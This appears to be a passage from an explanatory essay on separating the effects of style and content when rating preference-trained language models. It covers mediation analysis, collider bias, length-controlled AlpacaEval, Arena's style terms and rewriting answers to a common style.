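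One way to estimate it is to edit the answers to set their style, but this assumes that the editing leaves the content unchanged, which is often false. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compared descriptions of patients that language models wrote with and without a structured account of the patient's thinking. Using the account improved several features of the descriptions, and for two of them, over 90% of the improvement remained after a statistical adjustment for length. But the improvement in how the descriptions conveyed threat collapsed when the lengths were equal. The extra words described the threat, so cutting them would have removed content too.

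The other way is to leave the answers as they are and adjust for style statistically. We then have to measure everything that affects both the style and the verdict, such as the difficulty of the question. The two models' styles also have to overlap, since we can't learn how the starting model's answers would be rated with headings if it never uses any.

Robins and colleagues describe testing for missing common causes with a second experiment that randomly assigns both the treatment and the mediator. For style, a researcher could have an editor add headings to randomly chosen starting answers, then compare their scores with those of starting answers that already had headings. If the scores differ, something other than the headings probably explains part of the difference, unless the editing itself caused it.

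### An example with two controlled direct effects

Suppose raters score one answer at a time from 0 to 100. All of the starting model's answers share one plain style, all of the trained model's answers share one formatted style, and a skilled editor can put either model's content into either style. The average scores are invented:

| | Starting style | Trained style |
|---|---|---|
| Starting content | 50 | 60 |
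| Trained content | 56 | 70 |

The total effect of training is 70 − 50 = 20 points. The effect of the new content is 56 − 50 = 6 points in the starting style and 70 − 60 = 10 points in the trained style. Both are controlled direct effects, and both come from a fair comparison between two answers in the same style. A "style-neutral" effect of training therefore has no single value, and another style might give a different result again. A researcher who reports such an effect has to say which style she used.

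The content could matter more in the trained style because readers are more likely to notice a corrected dose when it has its own numbered step. The trained style adds 10 points to the starting content and 14 to the trained content, so style accounts for half or 70% of the total effect, depending on which content we hold fixed.

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, describe a way to split a total effect into three parts, which here gives

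20 = 6 + 10 + 4.

The 6 points come from changing only the content and the 10 from changing only the style. The remaining 4 appear only when both change, so the scores provide no basis for crediting them to one over the other.

A starting model's style varies with the prompt, so a researcher also has to decide whether to impose a common style or to give each trained answer the style that the starting model used for that prompt. The second option estimates what Steen and Vansteelandt call the natural direct effect. In medicine this quantity is controversial, because it depends on how a treated patient would have done with the mediator at its untreated level, and researchers usually can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. This is easier with language models, because developers can keep a copy of the starting model, have it answer the same prompt, and edit the trained model's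 answer to match the style of the starting model's answer. They would need several starting-model answers for each prompt, because the style still varies a little between attempts.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) provides a real case in which the result depended on the value at which the mediator, answer length, was set. Han trained a model to write short, plain answers, which cut their median length from more than 1,300 characters to 152. The answers then included expected warnings about financial products, such as the possibility of losing the money invested, about 22 percentage points less often. When Han assigned lengths to both versions of the model, the style-trained version gave the warnings 3 to 5 points less often at 400 characters or more, and there was no detectable difference at 200 characters or fewer.

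The comparison has the same form as a controlled direct effect, although the outcome was the presence of a warning, not a rater's verdict. The numbers are uncertain because Han's records aren't enough to confirm which version of the model produced each set of answers, and the two programs used to detect warnings often disagreed.

### Splitting the training into components

The controlled direct effect involves changing the style of finished answers. We could also imagine changing the training. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) defines a separable effect as the effect of one component of a treatment while the other components stay fixed.

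Robins and colleagues explain the idea with cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other toxins in cigarettes cause them in other ways. Researchers could find out what the other toxins do by comparing people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes with people who don't smoke, without setting any smoker's blood pressure to a chosen value. If the assumptions about nicotine hold, and nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and heart attacks, they could use an ordinary trial of quitting to predict the result before nicotine-free cigarettes go on sale. They could check the prediction later.

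Developers could train one copy of a language model on pairs of answers that differ only in content and another on pairs that differ only in style. Comparing the content-trained copy with the starting model would estimate the separable effect of the content component. This estimate is useful to a developer because it applies to a model she could build, whereas the results of a study with edited answers apply to texts that models might never write.

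The interpretation assumes that training on content doesn't change style and that training on style doesn't change content. Han's experiment gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. The training targeted only style, but the model left out more of the warnings, which are content, and the loss is large enough to matter to someone about to invest. The model also became slightly more likely to answer questions about social groups that didn't contain enough information for an answer. The share of these questions it answered rose by 0.82 percentage points on average after style training, and fell by 1.53 points in copies trained on the same prompts with the original, unsimplified answers. These two changes are small and come from three training runs of each kind.

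Developers who haven't run the separate trainings need further assumptions to estimate the effects from an ordinary before-and-after comparison. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) divides chemotherapy into two components, one that causes toxicity and one that kills cancer cells. The standard method for separating their effects can fail if something unmeasured, such as a patient's frailty, affects both toxicity and survival. The effects still exist as long as the two components can in principle be given separately, but researchers can no longer estimate their size from the trial.

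Loewinger and colleagues point out that medical attempts to remove a drug's noticeable effects, such as giving ketamine under anesthesia, also rely on separability. This approach is based on the assumption that what patients experience is separate from whatever else the drug does.

### Holding raters' beliefs fixed

In the invented example, the trained style added 10 points to the starting content. To find out how many of those points came from raters recognizing the style, a researcher can keep the style and use labels to fix what raters believe about the source.

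*Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) describes a trial that would do this for vaccines. Half of the participants get the vaccine and half get a placebo. The researchers then tell each person, at random, that she got the vaccine or that she got the placebo, whether or not it's true. Comparing people who were told the same thing shows what the vaccine does in the body, and comparing people who got the same injection shows how the belief changes their behavior. Researchers have run such trials with caffeine, alcohol and nicotine. Stensrud and colleagues know of none with vaccines, where the lie could lead someone to take dangerous risks. Misleading a rater about which model wrote a recipe is much less harmful, especially if the researcher tells her the truth afterwards.

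Suppose every rater is told that the answer comes from the older model, and the trained style now adds 7 points to the starting content instead of 10. Then 3 of the original 10 points came from raters recognizing the model, and the other 7 came from readability or another direct effect of the style.

This works only if raters believe the label over their own guess and the label affects the score only through their belief about the source. The result applies to one label and one set of answers. If every rater were told "newer model" instead, the 7 could be 6 or 9. The result also doesn't measure how much of the 14 points that the style added to the trained content came from raters recognizing the source.

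### Why comparing raters with the same guess can mislead

A simpler way to try to close the recognition path is to ask raters which model they think wrote the answer, and then compare scores only among raters who made the same guess, so that their beliefs are equal. This can give badly wrong results, even if the researcher assigned the answers to raters at random.

Stensrud and Dukes discuss the drug finasteride, which reduced the number of men who got prostate cancer. The men who got cancer despite taking it had more aggressive tumors on average than those who got cancer on placebo. The drug may have prevented only mild cancers without making any others worse. A larger share of the remaining cancers would then be aggressive, so comparing only the men with cancer would make the drug look dangerous.

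A rater's guess has two causes, the answer she reads and her own outlook. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. The two causes may be unrelated among raters as a whole, but they become related among raters who made the same guess. If outlook also affects the score, a comparison among those raters is biased.

Suppose 200 raters each score one answer. Half are enthusiasts about AI and half are skeptics, and the researcher randomly gives each half of each group an answer from the trained model and the rest an answer from the starting model. Enthusiasts give the starting answer 60 points and skeptics give it 40. The trained answer gets 5 points more from everyone. Their guesses have no influence on their scores, but they depend on outlook:

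- All 50 enthusiasts who read the trained answer guess "trained", and so do 25 of the 50 skeptics.
- Of those who read the starting answer, 25 of the 50 enthusiasts guess "trained", and none of the skeptics do.

The average scores are then as follows:

| Rater's guess | Starting answer | Trained answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trained model" | 60.0 | 58.3 | −1.7 |
| "Starting model" | 46.7 | 45.0 | −1.7 |
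| All raters | 50.0 | 55.0 | +5.0 |

The trained answer looks worse in both groups, although every rater would have scored it higher than the starting answer. This happens because sorting the raters by their guess undoes the random assignment. In the top row, all the raters who read the starting answer are enthusiasts, while a third of those who read the trained answer are skeptics.

Loewinger and colleagues produced the same reversal in a simulation about post-traumatic stress. At the FDA's 2024 meeting on MDMA, a consultant to the manufacturer had shown the results separately for patients who believed they got the drug and patients who believed they didn't. In the simulation, the treatment lowered every patient's symptoms when belief was held fixed, but something else, such as the patients' hopes beforehand, affected both their beliefs and their symptoms. Comparing all patients correctly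 showed a large benefit, but among patients with the same belief the treatment appeared harmful. The simulation shows that the error can be large enough to reverse a result, but not that it did so in the MDMA trials, where the hidden causes may have been weaker.

According to Stensrud and colleagues, comparing people who made the same guess about their treatment gives a causal effect when the treatment has no influence on the guesses. In that case, the blinding has worked and there is little reason to make the comparison. The comparison is least reliable when raters can identify the model from its style.

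Adding style to a regression can cause the same problem. Suppose the starting model writes long answers only on subjects it is strong on, while the trained model writes long answers on every subject. A regression that compares answers of equal length will match the starting model's best work with the trained model's average work, which makes the training look less useful than it was. Having both models answer the same prompts helps, because they are usually strong on the same subjects. But some bias can remain, because two answers from one model to the same prompt can also differ in both length and quality.

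The work of Robins and colleagues implies that researchers can estimate a controlled direct effect by comparing cases with the same value of the mediator, if nothing else affects both the mediator and the outcome. Loewinger and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that researchers cannot estimate this effect by sorting patients or by adding the mediator to a regression. When the mediator is style, though, researchers will rarely have good grounds for assuming that nothing else affects both it and the outcome.

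Some statisticians propose studying only the people who would have made the same guess whichever treatment they got. Loewinger and colleagues object that such people may be unusual or may not exist at all. Among raters, they might be the ones who pay least attention to style, so we would learn little from them about how other raters reach their verdicts.

Randomly assigned labels avoid the problem because the assignment doesn't depend on a rater's outlook. They can be useful even if many raters don't believe them. Chaibub Neto (2016), in *Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects*, proposes giving a randomly chosen half of the patients an encouraging message and using only the changes that the message causes. In simulations with hidden common causes, ordinary regression often reported placebo effects that did not exist, while this method did so only at the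 intended error rate. It did slightly worse at estimating the treatment's own effect when patients knew what they were taking.

Adapted to labels, the calculation is

effect of belief = change in score caused by the label / change in belief caused by the label.

Suppose that when an answer is labeled "newer model", the share of raters who believe the trained model wrote it rises from 40% to 70%, and its average score rises by 1.5 points. This belief therefore raises a rater's score by an average of 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 points. If the trained style by itself raises that share by 60 percentage points, recognition adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 points to the average score, the same as in the example where every rater believed the label. The calculation assumes that the belief raises scores by about the same amount among raters persuaded by the label as among those persuaded by the style.

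## Holding style constant by regression

Researchers can hold style constant without editing the answers, by estimating how raters would have voted if both answers had been equally long or had the same number of headings. Anyone who has the old votes can do this without collecting new ones. Two such adjustments appeared in 2024, one for AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model rates the answers, and one for Chatbot Arena (Arena), where the public rates them.

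### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions typical of what people asked an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, giving a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Long answers scored well with this judge. The designers did not correct for this at first because they had found a similar preference in people. But AlpacaEval became a public ranking, and developers could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

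They predict each verdict with a logistic regression. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and larger numbers approaching 100%. Their formula is

P(win) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) · γx].

- θm − θb is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight of length, which Dubois and colleagues estimate separately for each model. The function tanh levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and no difference counts as more than 1.
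- γx is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψm − ψb lets that difficulty matter more for some models than for others.

After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of logistic[(θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) · γx].

Setting the difference in length to zero in the regression estimates a controlled direct effect. For example, if we ignore the instruction term, a model term of 0.20 and a length term of 0.38 give the two invented win rates from earlier: logistic(0.58), or 64%, with the length term and logistic(0.20), or 55%, without it.

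To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer as concisely as possible, normally, or in as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, adjusted | Normal, raw | Normal, adjusted | Detailed, raw | Detailed, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
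| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Before the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo could beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time just by giving more detail, but afterwards the figure was 51.6%. The adjustment also worked well for Mixtral, whose three scores ended up within a point of one another.

The adjustment narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers much less for the older GPT-4, from 13.8 points to 12.2. Perhaps this model left out useful content when asked to be brief, in which case a gap should remain. Or perhaps nearly all its concise answers were shorter than the baseline's, which would make the effect of their length hard to separate from the model's general weakness.

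### The style terms in Chatbot Arena

Arena has to rank many models from votes on pairs of them. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other. Each language model gets a single number, its strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B).

If A's strength is 0.2 higher than B's, A should win about 55% of the votes. The site fits the strengths to all the votes at once, so it can rank two models that no visitor has compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

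Li and colleagues added four style terms to this formula:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + g1 · length + g2 · headings + g3 · bold + g4 · lists).

Each style feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. If one answer has 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other has 500, the length feature is 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 20 / 60, or about 0.33, which reflects that an extra 20 tokens matters much more when the answers are short. The adjusted ranking uses the models' strengths and ignores the style terms.

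Length had by far the largest weight. On the harder prompts, the adjustment lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, to third.

AlpacaEval's adjustment has a separate length weight for each model, whereas Arena's weights are the same for all models. Arena can therefore use votes on other models to adjust the score of a model that always writes long answers. But this assumes that extra length is worth the same whichever model wrote it, so 500 words of padding get the same deduction as 500 words of explanation.

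A researcher who compares one model before and after preference training can use the same formula with the two versions as the only competitors. The difference between their strengths is the trained version's estimated advantage when the measured style features are equal.

### Bias or trained trait?

Three open models near the top of AlpacaEval's ranking each fell eight places after the adjustment. All three had been preference-trained, and their answers averaged about 2,200 to 2,600 characters, versus the baseline's 2,049. The best of them, Snorkel's version of Mistral, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for length.

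But the adjustment doesn't penalize preference training as such. OpenAI and Anthropic also used preference training for GPT-4 and Claude, and those models rose in the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged only 1,140 characters, climbed 20 places. Rank is also a crude measure, since Guanaco-13B, near the bottom, fell 12 places when its win rate dropped from 3.5% to 3.0%.

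Whether the eight lost places correct a bias depends on why the answers were long. The adjustment removes an unfair advantage if a developer noticed that the judge favors length and trained the model to pad its answers. But if the people whose judgments trained the model wanted fuller explanations, and it learned to give them, the adjustment deducts part of what the training achieved. The regression can't distinguish these cases, because it contains only the verdicts, the lengths of the answers, and which model answered which instruction.

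Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder in their abstract, but they treat it as a mediator in their causal diagram and describe such variables as "undesirable mediators". Describing length as a mediator is a causal claim, but "undesirable" adds a judgment about what a test should reward, which no regression can establish. They are fairly open about this judgment. They say they want evaluations to prioritize content over style, and they list among their limitations the assumption that users would like to compare models at equal length.

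Li and colleagues were similarly open about what counts as a confounder. But they describe the adjusted strength as a better reflection of a model's "intrinsic ability", which is harder to defend because knowing how much to write and when a list would help is also an ability.

### Why agreement with human votes doesn't settle it

Dubois and colleagues report a result that seems to favor treating length as a bias. Across the 38 models that appeared in both AlpacaEval and Arena, adjusting AlpacaEval for length raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07), but suppose it is real.

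Arena had not yet introduced its own style adjustment, so its ranking included whatever effect length had on human voters. Suppose people vote for a much longer answer 5 percentage points more often than they would on its content alone, and the GPT-4 judge does so 15 points more often. The raw test then overstates the human preference for long answers by 10 points. Removing the whole effect of length makes the test understate that preference by 5 points, which halves the error and raises the correlation with human votes.

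The correlation would go up whether people had good reasons for those 5 points or were just impressed by long answers. The increase is therefore evidence that GPT-4 overvalued length compared with people, but not evidence about whether people were right to value it. A researcher could use Arena's style-adjusted ranking as the standard instead, but that means deciding in advance that style shouldn't count.

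The effect of controlling for style also depends on whose preferences are being predicted. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on millions of pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and tested how well they predicted preferences from other sources. Adding terms for length, lists, headings and bold text changed the results considerably when the preferences came from Arena visitors or GPT-4, but hardly at all when they came from trained annotators who followed written guidelines.

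This suggests that style influences casual votes more than careful ones. The annotators' guidelines may have led them to overlook formatting that ordinary readers find useful, so the difference does not show that their judgments are more correct than the visitors'.

### When length stands for something else

Longer answers may win because they contain more of what the rater wanted. If so, length is a proxy for completeness, and adjusting for it understates the effect of content.

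In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), language models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and language models graded the answers, usually against an official answer or a list of scoring criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to get higher marks, with a typical rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the grader. From these correlations alone, one might conclude that the graders were rewarding length.

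But the answers came from two model families that wrote at very different lengths. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about 230 characters per answer and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 520, yet their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. The large differences in quality were among Luna's three sets of answers, written with low, medium and high reasoning effort. Their average scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934, although their lengths were nearly equal.

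Lin's explanation is that an answer that covers more of the required points is both longer and better, while one family uses more words to cover the same points. A researcher who treated the correlation within questions as the effect of length, and adjusted everyone's marks accordingly, would lower Sonnet's marks for a habit that had not raised them.

This explanation is plausible, but an experiment that padded some answers without adding any points would test it more directly. A rank correlation also ignores how much better one answer is than another, so longer answers may have won narrowly on most questions and lost badly on a few. And the graders usually had an official answer to consult. A rater deciding which of two answers seems better without one may well be more impressed by length.

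The step-by-step reasoning that Li and colleagues mention can cause a similar problem. Suppose preference training teaches a model to write out its arithmetic, so it makes fewer mistakes. Its answers become longer and win more often. The regression will attribute some of those wins to length, even if the raters looked only at the final number. The reasoning is a true confounder of the effect of length on wins, because it causes both. Correcting for that inflated effect makes the training look less useful than it was.

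### Too little overlap between the models

To estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length, we need some of its answers at about that length. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. It can easily fail in a before-and-after comparison, because preference training may lengthen almost every answer.

Suppose the trained model's answers are always at least 300 words longer than the starting model's. It wins 60% of the time when its answer is 300 words longer and 70% when it is 500 words longer. A straight line through these two points predicts a 45% win rate at equal length, which would mean that training made the content worse. But if the first 300 extra words have no effect on raters and only the words beyond them do, the win rate at equal length would be 60%. The votes are consistent with both estimates, so the result depends on which formula the researcher chooses.

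D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, suspect that this happened in their own experiments. They trained a small Llama model in 20 ways and scored the results with length-controlled AlpacaEval. One version, which learned to imitate a stronger model's answers, gained 6.99 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. Its answers also grew by an average of 1,883 characters. On one edition of MixEval-Hard, a test whose questions have known answers, its best gain was only 2.45 points, compared with 7.65 for the most successful version.

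They point out that AlpacaEval does not check for positivity, so its estimate may be wrong for a model that always writes more than the baseline. The mismatch could also have other causes. The two tests contain different kinds of questions, and the stronger model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, which is also AlpacaEval's judge. The imitator may also have picked up other features of style that the judge favors.

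Very long answers did not always get a high adjusted score. Another version wrote 12,669 more characters per answer than the original, and its adjusted score fell by 22.29 points, although its results on MixEval-Hard changed little. When there is no overlap, the adjusted score may be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking the model for shorter or longer answers until the lengths overlap. This would help, but the request may change the content of the answers as well as their length. That may be why the older GPT-4's concise answers in the table above still scored much lower after the adjustment.

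A dishonest developer can create a lack of overlap on purpose. Dubois and colleagues describe the trick:

1. The developer finds the few instructions on which the model gives a much better answer than the baseline, at about the same length.
2. She leaves those answers alone and cuts all the others down to a few characters.
3. The tested model now loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever the lengths are equal.
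4. The regression attributes the losses to shortness. When the length term is set to zero, the model seems excellent.

They tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as expected for answers mostly a few characters long, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a regularization penalty, which keeps the weight of length small unless the evidence for it is strong. With the penalty, the regression attributed more of the losses to the model itself, and the score fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

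A simpler adjustment, which averages the win rate among answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate among shorter ones, did much worse. The trick raised that score by 40.8 points. A few good long answers can determine half of that average.

The starting model imagined earlier, which writes long answers only on its strong subjects, would produce much the same pattern without anyone cheating.

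### Style features left out of the formula

A regression adjusts only for measured features. Li and colleagues counted tokens, headings, bold text and lists, so their adjusted strengths still included the effects of a cheerful tone, a confident manner and favorite words such as "nuanced".

Arena later added two of the missing features, the number of emojis and the tone of the answers. A language model sorted the answers into five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the change, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. So when Arena adjusted only for length and formatting, some models still ranked higher because of their tone.

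Tone also shows how hard it is to separate style from what the user asked for. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask a model to insult them for fun. For a request like "Roast me", a harsh tone is most of the content. A regression that gives tone the same weight on every prompt will treat a requested insult the same as irrelevant rudeness.

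The adjustment is too small if the regression leaves out a style feature and too large if it includes one that also reflects content. Both errors can occur in the same regression, and they don't reliably cancel. Adding more features reduces the first error but may increase the second.

Estimating weights for more features also requires more votes. *MedArena* estimated the weights of five style features from only 1,571 votes by clinicians. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. Yet length had no statistically detectable effect once the formula included the other features, and the researchers concluded that it doesn't meaningfully contribute to perceived quality.

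The estimated weight of length was 0.118, with a plausible range from −0.073 to 0.322, so the effect could be zero or fairly large. Longer answers usually contain more bold text too, so it is hard to tell which of the two the clinicians liked. Among the 153 votes with an explanation, the most common reason was depth and detail, so at least some of the extra length was probably useful content. A before-and-after comparison with 200 prompts would leave even more uncertainty.

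Lists had a negative weight in *MedArena*, meaning that clinicians tended to prefer answers with fewer lists when the other features were equal. Adjusting for style can therefore raise the score of a model whose style readers dislike. The adjustment changed little overall in this case, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after it, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third. But the adjustment could matter more when comparing one model before and after training than it did among these commercial assistants, because the difference in style may be much more consistent.

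### Waiting time as a style feature

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models by votes that people cast while using a chat application. Its published scores are adjusted for length, formatting and loading time. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

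Adjusting for formatting is easier to justify here than in most rankings. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned unformatted text when Scale AI used them through OpenAI's API, so some of their disadvantage may come from the API rather than their training. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they take a delay as a sign of careful thought. If so, loading time affects votes through what people infer about the model, much as a recognizable style does, and adjusting for loading time removes a bias.

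But some models use the time to reason before they answer, and Claude models did better on difficult prompts with this extra reasoning than without it. Adjusting only for loading time dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. The drop may partly correct for voters trusting slow answers more and partly penalize the model for reasoning. Votes on answers as the models happened to write them can't separate these effects. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting because of this kind of problem.

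## Holding style constant by rewriting the answers

A researcher can also rewrite the answers so that raters vote on two texts in the same style. This solves the problem of overlap, because an editor can add headings to a starting model's answer even if that model never uses them. The editor can also equalize tone and recurring phrases, which are hard to measure for use in a regression.

### The procedure

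1. The researcher chooses a target style and describes it precisely enough that two editors would produce similar texts, for example "plain paragraphs, about 200 words, no headings, neutral tone".
2. An editor rewrites both answers into that style without knowing which model wrote which.
3. Someone else compares each rewritten answer with its original and looks for facts, conditions or steps that the editor dropped, changed or added.
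4. A separate group of people reads the rewritten pairs and guesses which answer came from the trained model.
5. New raters see the rewritten pairs in random order and vote, and the researcher calculates the win rate as usual.

The editor should rewrite every answer, even one already in the target style. Otherwise any clumsiness from rewriting will affect only one side of the comparison. The researcher can measure this clumsiness by asking raters to choose between original answers and paraphrases in the same style. If raters usually prefer the originals, the rewriting is making the answers worse.

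When a rewritten answer fails the content check, repairing it is better than dropping the pair. The failures will tend to be answers whose content and style are closely connected, such as recipes, so dropping them would change what kinds of questions the study covers.

Fixed rules can standardize formatting without an editor. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a set of rules that turn markup and unusual characters into plain text. They changed 46.2% of the abstracts that language models had rewritten and 17.1% of the human-written ones. Such rules are unlikely to add or drop a fact, but they leave length, tone and wording unchanged.

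### Choosing the target style

Since the effect of content can depend on the style, the choice of target determines what the experiment estimates.

- If the target is the starting model's style, the win rate estimates how much training improved the content for readers who get it in the old style. A developer might want to know this if she is thinking of keeping the new content and dropping the new manner. But if the old style was brief, the editor may have to cut content to make the trained answers fit.
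- If the target is the trained model's style, the win rate estimates the improvement in content as users of the trained model would encounter it. Here the editor may have too little material, and may pad the starting answers or add facts to them.
- If the target is a third style, such as that of an encyclopedia, the win rate estimates the improvement in content for readers who get it in that style. This would suit a company that reformats every answer for its own website. Both answers also undergo a similar amount of editing.

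Language models that judge answers tend to favor their own, which researchers call self-preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing words with synonyms reduced this tendency. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, and the judge became better at recognizing its own answer.

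They suspect that once the styles matched, the judge favored the answer whose opinion it shared. Alternatively, the paraphrasing may have left traces, since only the competitor's answer was paraphrased.

### When the rewriter is also preference-trained

Human editors are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answers. That model is usually preference-trained too, and may give both answers the style that the researcher wants to remove. For example, she might ask for neutral prose and get two friendly, tidy answers full of phrases the model often uses. The two answers would still share a style, but it would be close to the trained model's. She would then be estimating the effect of content in the trained style and reporting it as the effect in a neutral one.

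The rewriter may also change one answer more than the other. The trained model's answer already resembles what the rewriter would have written, so the rewriter may leave it almost unchanged while thoroughly revising the starting model's answer. If the rewriter corrects an arithmetic error or adds a missing warning, it makes some of the improvements that preference training would have made, and the training looks less useful than it was.

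There is good evidence that language models do not rewrite text neutrally. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewriting made personal narratives more conventional, whichever model and instructions the researchers used. The study could not determine whether preference training or some other stage was responsible. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested programs that predict an author's traits from a text. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the programs more often classified the authors as older people with stronger moral concerns. Human readers might not notice such changes.

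A researcher could have the starting model do the rewriting, since it can't add anything that only preference training taught, but it may follow the instructions less reliably. She could also use rewriters from two model families and see whether the results agree. Specific instructions also seem to help. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays were less alike when the models revising them had received an expert's comments than when they had not.

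### What disappears with the style

Even a perfect editor would have to decide which parts of an answer are style. Suppose someone asks how long a 6 kg frozen turkey takes to thaw, and the trained model answers:

> **In the fridge**
> Thawing takes about 12 hours per kilogram, so 6 × 12 = 72 hours, or three days. It can take a day longer if your fridge is very cold.
>
> **In cold water**
> Thawing takes about 70 minutes per kilogram, so 6 × 70 = 420 minutes, or seven hours. The water needs changing every 30 minutes.
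>
> Thawing the turkey on the counter is unsafe because bacteria can grow on the outside while the middle is still frozen.

We can remove four features that people often count as part of a trained model's style, one after another.

The headings contained information the reader needs. Without them, the answer gives 12 hours per kilogram and then 70 minutes per kilogram, and the reader no longer knows that the longer time is for the fridge. A careful editor would start the sentences with "In the fridge" and "In cold water" to keep that information after removing the headings.

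To remove the hedges, the editor cuts "about" and the sentence on very cold fridges. The reader now thinks that 72 hours is exact, and won't start a day early if her fridge is very cold. If the answer had also included the sentence "Thawing times can vary", the editor could have cut it and lost almost no information, because a reader couldn't learn from it when they vary or by how much.

Without the warning, the reader doesn't learn that thawing a turkey on the counter is dangerous, and she may well do it if she has forgotten to start on time. Some trained models add warnings to nearly everything, and it may be fair to call that a stylistic habit, but this warning is a recommendation with a reason.

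Removing the worked steps leaves "Three days. Seven hours. Change the water every 30 minutes." Both times are still correct, but a reader with a 4 kg turkey can't work out her own time, and nobody can check the arithmetic.

Hedges are the hardest to classify, because the degree of confidence is a matter of style, but "about 12 hours" makes a different claim from "exactly 12 hours". One practical test is to list the questions a reader could answer from the original, such as how long a smaller turkey takes or whether the counter is safe. If she can't answer them from the rewrite, the editor has removed content.

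Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Rubrics on Trial* while testing whether particular grading criteria are useful. In their example, a model must pick the prime number from 21, 27 and 29, and a criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Editing an answer to violate the criterion removes both steps and leaves only "Answer: (C)". A judge then prefers the version with the steps, although a single sentence could have justified choosing 29 just as well.

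Their solution is to write a new answer that is as good as possible without the feature, and then add the feature to it. Grading with their criteria identified the better answer 76.1% of the time on average with the original method and 79.2% with both methods. This suggests that an editor who removes a feature to compare two language models should look for another way to convey what it conveyed. But rewriting more freely also makes more of the content the editor's own.

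### How much content real rewrites lose

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used rewriting to test reward models in *RM-Bench*. They collected a good and a bad answer to each of 1,327 prompts. Most of the answers came from GPT-4o, which normally formats its answers with Markdown headings and lists. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a plain version of each answer, and summarized the plain version to make a concise one.

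This gives three versions of the good answer and three of the bad one, so there are nine ways to pair them. In "easy" pairs, the good answer is longer or has more formatting. In "normal" pairs, the styles match. In "hard" pairs, the bad answer is longer or has more formatting. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of pair.

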